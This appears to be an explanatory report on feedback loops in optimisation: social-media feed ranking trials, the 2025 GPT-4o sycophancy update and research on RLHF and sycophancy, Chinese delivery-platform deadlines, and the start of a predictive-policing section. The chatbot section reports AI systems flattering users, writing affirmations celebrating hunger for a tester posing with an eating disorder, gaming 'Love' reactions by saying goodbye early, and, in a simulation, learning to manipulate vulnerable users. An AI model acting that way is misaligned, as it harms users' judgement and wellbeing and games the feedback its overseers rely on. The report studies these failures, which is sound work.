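Meta could not censor the findings, and the academics had the final say over the text, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the normal feed around the election to suppress false claims of voter fraud. Using other Facebook data, they found that untrustworthy news fell by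 about 24% as a share of news views during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the normal feed's figure by 24% throughout the trial, the gap without them would have been about 22%. This estimate is rough, because the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently and the changes were in place for only part of the trial. Still, it suggests that the study made Facebook's usual ranking look better than it was. The dispute matters less for the polarisation result, though the emergency changes may also have made the normal feed less polarising.

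Meta said it had been open about the measures. Courthouse News reported that the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had disclosed them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The same problem could affect other trials, since Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description updated in June 2026, says the models behind the feed still change often.

### Experiments on Twitter and X

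Research on Twitter, which became X in July 2023, shows more clearly what engagement ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all of them in random order.

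The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a unit based on how much a measure normally varies), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. When Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people wanted to see overall, but a bad one for political tweets.

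*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile posts change how people feel. The researchers gave 1,256 X users a browser extension in which a language model scored political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of the features made up about 11% of the average feed. After three days with the normal feed, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others for a week.

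People who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The trial found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Switching to a chronological feed is a much less targeted change. On Facebook it removed uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, which may be why a week of targeted reranking had an effect and three months of chronological order did not.

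*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that suggests another reason. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

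The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. The volunteers in the 2020 study had also used the algorithm before the trial removed it. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

### Why these trials miss the loop

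All these experiments change the feed for some people and leave it the same for everyone else. A political party that made its posts more negative to suit the ranking will not change them back when a few thousand volunteers get a different feed. Its posts reach both groups in the trial, so comparing the groups cannot reveal the harm those posts do.

Suppose every party made the change the Polish party described, from 50% negative posts to 80%. Suppose also that the ranking favours negative posts, so that they make up 85% of the party posts people see. If a trial gives one user a chronological feed, negative posts fall to 80% of the party posts that user sees, so the trial measures an effect of 5 percentage points. Without the ranking, the parties would have stayed at 50%, so the full effect is 35 points. A larger sample would make the 5-point estimate more precise but would not correct the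 underestimate.

Another limitation, which Iyer notes, is that people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. The Twitter audit has a similar limitation, because the newest tweets came from people who may already have learned which tweets the ranking promotes.

Cunningham (2023) estimates that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments would measure, partly because they changed individual users' feeds, and only for a short time. The experiments could not reliably detect an effect below about 0.03 SD. Multiplied by 10 or 20, an effect of that size would be 0.3 to 0.6 SD, a large part of the 1.1 SD by which affective polarisation in the US grew over four decades.

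Cunningham doubts that the true effect is so large. American polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among groups that used the internet least. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan material, and polarisation has not risen consistently in other countries with social media. These are better reasons for doubt than the experiments' null results.

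A trial has to change the incentives of the people who post to detect the whole loop. One way is to assign ranking rules at random to whole countries or language communities and wait for publishers to adapt. Facebook already used different ranking rules in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, though it did not choose those countries at random. A trial would need many countries or communities, because an election or a war in one could hide the effect. Another way is to give randomly chosen publishers no ranking credit for angry comments and see whether their later posts change. This would measure adaptation directly, but would understate it if publishers copied one another.

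A trial planned for 2026 and 2027 will test different ranking designs in "parallel worlds" on a news feed run by Graze Social, according to the AEA RCT Registry, which lists randomised trials in economics. Clicks in each world will affect later rankings in that world, and the researchers will measure how far the worlds diverge. Posts drop out of the feed within 48 hours, so the researchers can repeat the process many times. The trial should capture how readers' clicks and the rankings affect each other, but it will probably miss most adaptation by publishers, who have little reason to change their output for one experimental feed.

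### Other goals for ranking

An alternative to counting reactions is to ask people what they want to see. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, the top ten were less angry and less partisan. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties between equally popular tweets in favor of the less hostile one greatly reduced this problem, at least in such a small pool.

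Platforms also have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they have to predict most of the answers. Many already do this to some extent, and experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using such surveys can help retain users.

Another approach is to favour posts that appeal across political divides. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this and three related rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has recently grown in the US over two and a half years.

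| Ranking | Effect on polarisation | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | Not significant | Less time on Facebook and Reddit |
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042 SD | Less time on Facebook and Reddit |
| Add news from varied, credible sources | −0.044 SD | Worse user experience (−0.068 SD) |
| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | Not significant | Worse user experience (−0.064 SD) |
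| Prefer posts likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant | Less time on X |

The new rankings had little effect on how long people spent on the platforms. Across all five rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had become so infuriating that the new rankings came as a relief. The benefits were also small. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and support for political violence, empathy for opponents and knowledge of the news were not among them.

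Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because publishers and politicians would then have a reason to post more constructively. Their trial could not test this, and publishers could instead learn to exploit the ranking. In the version that favours posts with appeal to both parties, a language model guesses what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable. That guess is another proxy measure, so publishers could learn to write posts that the model rates highly, just as they learned to write posts that drew comments.

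## A chatbot trained on user approval

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the language model that its chatbot ChatGPT then used. Four days later it began withdrawing the new version, which praised users and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Publishers on Facebook studied people's reactions and changed what they wrote, but a chatbot company can use people's reactions directly to train the program that writes the answers.

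### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good example answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

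The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the aim for ChatGPT's personality as being "useful, supportive, and respectful" of different values. That aim is vague, and a thumbs-up is only a proxy for it, because people can give one to an answer that merely pleases them.

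The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

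Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

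### What the tests showed

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results of its offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines discouraged it.

Expert testers then talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says instead that the team responsible for the model's tone found the candidate too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that is right, managers overrode a specific warning, and the company accepted part of the harm.

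Safety evaluations missed the problem because they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Users with the new version seemed to like it and, according to The Decoder, came back more often.

OpenAI trusted these favourable numbers over a few testers' subjective unease, but they were weak evidence that the testers were wrong. The offline evaluations did not measure sycophancy, and the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. The A/B test was therefore likely to give a good result whether or not the answers were good for people.

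A/B testing alone can also push a chatbot towards sycophancy. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company that releases only the updates that bring users back is optimising for return visits, even if no reward signal includes them. This pressure is probably weaker than the pressure from training, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it would remain even if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were removed from training.

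After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it could now block a release over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The blocking rule addresses the mistake most directly, though managers still have to use it. The volunteer trial may help less, because volunteers can enjoy flattery too.

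### How ratings produce agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If every agreeing answer scores Δ more than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ). With βΔ = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 54%, and with βΔ = 2 it rises to 76%. A model that never agreed with the false belief in the first place would not change.

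Shapira and his co-authors tested how often reward models, which are programs that predict what people will prefer, favour agreement with a user's mistake. They wrote prompts containing a mistake, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average than correcting ones for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. Training on approval can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority, and an average score may hide that increase.

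They also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will prefer an answer that repeats it. Thumbs ratings come from the person who asked the question.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user. In the example, a penalty of Δ would return agreement to 30%. But agreement is hard to detect, since an answer can support a false belief through its choice of facts alone, and the chatbot may learn in training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

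Meta has tried training on live reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of its assistant to earn "Love" reactions, hearts that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
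|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learnt to say goodbye, sometimes when the user had barely begun. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues' trial is good evidence that users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality, but only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because they did not measure whether the model agreed with false beliefs.

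Williams and Carroll (2024) found a worse result in a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learnt to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. An A/B test that measured average approval could easily miss this.

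### Effects on judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people. In one of its three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect.

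These experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than one with the neutral chatbot.

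### Whom people consult

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. People normally prefer to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contact (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with others as before.

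Using a chatbot at all may affect how much time people spend with others more than being flattered by one does. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) reports a trial in which 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The longer break increased the time people spent socialising and the number of people they met, and slightly reduced loneliness. Most participants used AI mainly for work, so the trial provides little evidence about flattering advice.

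Some people seem to hand over their judgement. One participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a user who had asked an AI companion for relationship advice told it, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible." These remarks show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

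*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) gives better figures from 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An automated classifier found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of them (about one in 1,300). Milder cases were much more common in some subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In these cases Claude might, for example, call a partner "toxic" after hearing one side, or write messages that the user seemed to send unchanged.

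### Ratings from people already influenced

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but the ratings favour conversations that leave users with false beliefs they still hold.

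People whose beliefs a chatbot has distorted could then give the ratings that train its next version, completing the feedback loop. But a company can weaken that link. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of distorting answers. None of these studies follows influenced users' ratings into another round of training, so there is no good estimate of the loop gain.

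### From individual users to a society

More than a billion people now use AI, so even rare effects involve many people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, out of 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The estimate applies a rate measured on Claude to chatbots with different users and training. It also only adds up individual harms, whereas a systemic effect would come from how those harms interact.

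Cheng and colleagues examined letters that participants had written to the other person in a quarrel. Of those who got disapproving answers from a chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got endorsing ones. Suppose two people are both partly at fault in a quarrel, and each consults a chatbot and decides independently whether to apologise. At these rates, the chance that neither apologises is 0.25², or about 6%, with disapproving answers and 0.5², or 25%, with endorsing ones. A moderate drop in each person's likelihood of apologising therefore quadruples the chance that neither does. This is only an illustration, because real people respond to each other and a letter in an experiment is not an actual apology.

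Evidence of change across a whole population is much more limited. Potentially distorting conversations became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. Trials like Kraut and Yang's also share a weakness with the Facebook experiments, because participants' friends presumably kept using AI as before.

### Newer models and the case for warmth

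Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on disputes in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong. The models sided with the user in 51% of them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use in March and April 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures are not comparable with the 51%, because many of Claude's users had presumably done nothing wrong.

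Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users argued with it, compared with 9% where they didn't. Users argued in 21% of relationship conversations and in 15% of others. If arguing had the same effect in every subject, this difference would add only about half a percentage point to the rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Most of the gap in sycophancy between relationship conversations and others must have another cause, perhaps that Claude usually gets only one person's account.

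To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic trained its next models on invented relationship dilemmas. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against written principles, so the training did not depend on whether a user was pleased. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.7 and need their own tests.

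Many people value a warm chatbot, and some of the benefits are real. Participants in the three-week trial felt better after talking to the sycophantic version. In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which some users of companion chatbots were both less lonely and more dependent. Anthropic also found that some people had turned to Claude because they could not afford or reach a professional, and without a chatbot they might get no advice at all.

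Cheng and colleagues varied friendliness and agreement separately and found that a friendly tone had no significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. A developer could therefore train a chatbot to stop giving unearned approval while keeping its friendly tone. That tone may still pose some risk on questions of fact, since *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that a warm style made people more likely to accept a chatbot's answer, particularly when they had conflicting information.

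## Delivery times on Chinese food platforms

Riders, the scooter couriers for China's food delivery platforms, supply data on every trip, which the platforms use to decide how long future trips should take. Meituan, the largest platform, and its rival Ele.me, now Taobao Flash Sale, wanted food to arrive quickly and on time. They measured this by delivery time and late orders, neither of which shows whether a rider ran a red light.

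### How a platform sets a deadline

Meituan's software assigns orders across a whole city every 30 seconds. *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how it does this. The software first predicts the sequence of stops each available rider would make if given the new order. It then gives each pairing of rider and order a "time score", based on how late the food would be, and a "distance score", based on how much further the rider would have to go. Finally, it looks for the set of assignments with the best total score.

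The software learns to predict these sequences from riders' habits. It treats the probability of a route r as proportional to e^(−g(r)), where g(r) is a weighted sum of features such as distance, time and the rider's preferences. Training picks the weights that give the highest probability to the routes riders actually took. *MRGRP* (2025) describes a newer Meituan system, trained on 10 million real routes, that cut the average error in predicted arrival times by 14.61%. But if riders save time by breaking traffic laws, a more accurate forecast will predict those shorter times.

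The rider's delivery time starts when the customer orders, so a slow kitchen leaves less time to ride. Riders interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) said they got longer deadlines when they carried several orders, and could claim six extra minutes, up to twice, when a restaurant was slow. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports that Meituan sets the delivery time to the longest of four estimates. One comes from a machine learning model that uses data on the order and local supply and demand. The others are "protection times" based on conditions in the city, the usual length of each stage of a delivery, and distance.

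In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", an investigation that Chuang (2020) translated into English. It reported that freelance riders lost half their fee if an order was even a minute late. Full-time riders worked from local stations, and too many late orders could reduce the income of everyone at a station, including its manager. Riders usually carried several orders at once, so a delay to one also delayed the next. One rider waited so long for a hospital lift that his next six orders were late.

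### How deadlines tighten

Riders given 35 minutes have to aim to arrive sooner, because one slow lift would otherwise make them late. Suppose they take some risks and usually arrive in 32. The software learns that 32 minutes is normal and makes that the next deadline. Riders still need a margin, so they hurry more.

For the later rounds, suppose the fastest possible trip takes 20 minutes and riders use 80% of the extra time before the deadline. Each new deadline is the previous round's usual arrival time. The last column shows what happens if the platform never sets a deadline below 30 minutes.

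| Round | Deadline | Usual arrival | Deadline with a 30-minute minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 32 | 35 |
| 2 | 32 | 29.6 | 32 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 30 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 24.9 | 30 |

Shortening one deadline by a minute shortens the next by 0.8 minutes, so the loop gain is 0.8. The first cut of three minutes therefore grows toward a total of 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15 minutes, and the deadline falls from 35 minutes toward 20. Adding three minutes to every prediction would keep the deadline at 35 minutes.

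Meituan's rule of using the longest of four time estimates sets a minimum for deadlines only if at least one estimate stays the same when riders speed up. The estimate based on distance might stay the same, but the one based on the usual length of each stage would presumably fall. False records could also tighten deadlines. Renwu found that riders stuck waiting for a lift sometimes marked an order as delivered before they had delivered it, at the risk of a 500-yuan fine. A model trained on those records would learn delivery times that nobody had achieved.

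Actual delivery deadlines did shrink. A former Meituan station manager told Renwu that the maximum time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. But the platform had sent him notices to speed up, which suggests that managers chose at least some of the cuts. Better dispatching can also save time without adding risk. Liang and colleagues report that average delivery time fell by 20.96% between 2019 and 2022, while the distance per order fell from 2 km to 1.5 km and pickups became 16% faster. These figures don't show how much of the fall in delivery time, if any, came from software learning from hurried riders.

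Customers also got used to faster delivery. One man in Shanghai used to watch a 45-minute television episode while he waited for his food. Once deliveries were taking about 26 minutes, he found a wait of just over 30 unbearable and called the rider five times. Impatience like his gave riders another reason to hurry and competing platforms a reason to promise even faster delivery.

### What the goal left out

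The goal of fast delivery left out the safety of riders and others on the road. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that riders want to earn a decent wage in a "safe and stable environment", but they give no accident figures. The benefits they report are faster deliveries, shorter trips, lower costs and lower carbon emissions.

Their figures also suggest that riders spent more time exposed to traffic. Full-time riders each delivered about 109% more orders per day. If the shorter distance per order applies to the same riders, they travelled nearly 60% further each day.

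Riders told Renwu that Meituan's navigation sometimes sent them against the traffic, in one case for nearly two kilometres. A video blogger who worked as a rider for a few days found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and based her estimated time on that route. A rider who obeyed the law would therefore start out behind schedule.

The company could change the system's goal. During the pandemic, when riders were scarce, Meituan tolerated late deliveries and set the system to prioritise completing orders over punctuality.

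### Did deadlines cause the accidents?

Renwu's reporters investigated for six months and spoke to about 30 riders, who appear under pseudonyms. Their reporting is good evidence of how the pressure worked, but not of how often it caused a crash. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the magazine that shrinking time limits must be the most important cause of the growing number of accidents. Her book on riders draws on 200 interviews in 19 cities. But according to an endorsement printed in the book, the Renwu article was based on her fieldwork, so her opinion and the article are not independent evidence.

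Police figures show that the work was dangerous. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents involving food and parcel delivery in Shanghai in 2017, with 9 people killed and 134 injured. Renwu cites 196 accidents and 155 casualties involving riders in Chengdu in 2018. Neither report adjusts for the number of trips or compares accidents before and after deadlines were shortened. Deliveries were growing quickly, so accidents could have increased even if each trip was as safe as before.

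Pay per order is the strongest rival explanation. An Ele.me rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. He would have that reason to hurry even without deadlines. *Study on Instant Delivery Service Riders' Safety and Health* links payment by the job with long hours, fatigue and running red lights. Customer ratings add to the pressure on full-time riders, some of whom climbed more than twenty floors to avoid a bad review.

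Traffic and equipment also affect the risk of injury. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, a review of research, finds that the risk is highest in peak hours, at night, in bad weather and at junctions. It also links the risk to strict deadlines, because riders may speed or ride against the traffic when a deadline coincides with congestion. None of the riders Renwu interviewed had a scooter that met the national standard, which limits speed to 25 km/h, and most of their scooters could reach about 40 km/h.

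Riding 3 kilometres at 40 km/h instead of 25 saves only 2.7 minutes (4.5 minutes instead of 7.2). In Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), a rider in Tianjin says that deliveries inside some housing compounds used to take at least 20 minutes because he had to leave his scooter at the gate. Letting riders bring their scooters in, or getting restaurants to cook faster, could save more time than speeding does.

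Deadlines probably caused some accidents, but the evidence can't show how many. A platform could test this convincingly by giving randomly chosen riders more time without changing their pay, then comparing their accidents per trip with those of other riders. No platform appears to have published such a test.

### Extra minutes and safety checks

The platforms responded within two days of Renwu's article. Ele.me let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, which critics said shifted responsibility onto customers. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me also promised to stop punishing riders with good records for late deliveries. Caixin (2020) reported that Meituan apologised and promised eight extra minutes per delivery, lower penalties and more time in dangerous weather.

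Eight minutes is more than the margin needed to stop the loop in the example, if Meituan adds it to every deadline and riders use it to slow down. Riders paid per order might instead use the extra time to carry another meal.

Earlier safety measures had targeted the riders and had not changed the deadlines. Meituan's app sometimes made riders stop mid-delivery to watch a safety video, and one rider who pulled over to watch sprained his ankle when a bicycle hit him. In Shanghai's Pudong district, police made riders wear numbered electronic vests and deducted points for traffic offences. Renwu's reporters found that more than 70% of riders on one avenue wore the vests in the daytime, when more police were on duty, but far fewer did after dark.

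### China's rules on the algorithm's objective

In guidance published on 26 July 2021, China's market regulator and six other agencies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, to set targets such as on-time rates by "taking the middle", and to relax delivery deadlines.

Taking the middle delivery time gives riders longer, but may not stop deadlines from shrinking. Suppose five riders make the same trip in 26, 29, 32, 35 and 38 minutes. The strictest algorithm would set the next deadline at 26 minutes, and taking the middle would set it at 32. But if riders then hurry to beat 32 minutes, the middle time falls too. A safer minimum would be based on how long the trip takes a rider who obeys traffic laws, which a platform can't learn from trips in which riders broke them.

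China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also cover software that assigns work. They require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, including in how their systems allocate orders, set working hours and impose penalties. Companies have since used the state's wording to describe their own software. Hema, Alibaba's grocery service, says it never sets the shortest time or the "strictest algorithm" as a goal for its delivery algorithm. Outsiders would need Hema's data to check whether deadlines changed.

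China Labour Bulletin's 2023 report on the food delivery industry, *中国外卖行业研究报告*, argued that regulation had come late and that companies were only reacting to it. *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商，覆盖2500万人* (Zhao, 2026) describes years of voluntary trials with uneven standards, in which a platform that changed first risked losing out to its rivals. That risk is a good argument for rules that bind every platform at once.

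In March 2026 the national trade union federation and three other bodies issued guidelines for negotiating over platforms' algorithms and work rules. In April the state issued guidelines saying that platforms should listen to unions and workers' representatives before changing how they allocate orders, set pay or estimate delivery times. By 10 November, 18 companies in delivery, ride-hailing and road freight had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, and Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale had ended fines for lateness.

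Meituan had tried this with some full-time riders in 2022 and with freelance riders in the city of Quanzhou from December 2024. It replaced the fines with a points system. Riders lose points for late deliveries, and those who lose too many must take training or stop accepting orders for a while. One late meal no longer costs a rider money directly, so there is less reason to run a red light, but a rider close to suspension still has a reason to hurry. Taobao Flash Sale pays bonuses for high service scores. Late deliveries lower the score, and losing a bonus can cost a rider as much as a fine.

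Other changes deal with the omission more directly. A system launched in parts of Suzhou in July 2026 records how long a rider waits at red lights and adds that time to the deadline. According to *美团推进算法治理优化* (Yunfei, 2026), Meituan has also been adding time based on the average wait at each junction. The Suzhou system gives riders less reason to run red lights, because it adds time only when they wait. With an average, a rider who runs the light still gets the extra time without waiting.

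Meituan also makes riders log off after 12 hours of work. In a trial, it cut waiting time at restaurants by 18% per order from a year earlier. In 2025 it spent 70 million yuan on about 1.28 million rewards for obeying traffic laws, or roughly 55 yuan each. *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (Weng and Yu, 2021) proposed a broader change, an algorithm that minimises riders' waiting time while guaranteeing customers a set standard of service.

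### Results so far

In some trial cities, late orders rose by only about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12% after fines for late deliveries ended, according to China Ningbo Net's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). The report does not name the cities or say how they compared with places that kept the fines. One rider said he no longer panicked at red lights. Another said the change made little difference because he was usually on time, and that he would rather have five or ten more minutes per delivery.

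These results are reassuring for customers, but they offer little evidence about safety. Lateness may have barely risen because platforms also gave riders more time, or because riders kept hurrying to complete more orders. Accident rates from before and after the change would help to settle the question, but neither the platforms nor the regulators appear to have published them. The effect on riders' total pay is also unclear, since lower bonuses or fewer orders could offset the end of fines.

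China's new injury insurance could provide some of the missing data. It covers riders injured while carrying out an order, even if they have no employment contract, and has applied nationwide since July 2026. By the end of that month it had enrolled 34.59 million people across all kinds of platform work. If the authorities published each platform's claims per million deliveries, researchers could compare injury rates before and after a change in deadlines, though they would have to adjust for claims from newly insured riders.

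## Police patrols, welfare checks and systems that learn from their own decisions

Police forces and welfare offices find crime and mistaken claims partly by looking for them. If software directs where they look, it also affects what goes into the records it will learn from next. A delivery platform times every trip, even if its deadlines make riders hurry. But a police force has no record of an offence that nobody saw or reported, and a welfare office that approves an application without investigating never learns what an investigation would have found.

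Lenders and employers have the same problem, since they see outcomes only for the people they accept. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates "reported" incidents, which residents bring to the police, from "discovered" incidents, which officers find on patrol. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers.

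The best-known program of this kind was PredPol, which several American police forces used to plan patrols. Its purpose was to help prevent crime, but its proxy measure was recorded incidents. It treated crimes like earthquakes, which have aftershocks, and estimated the crime rate in an area at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

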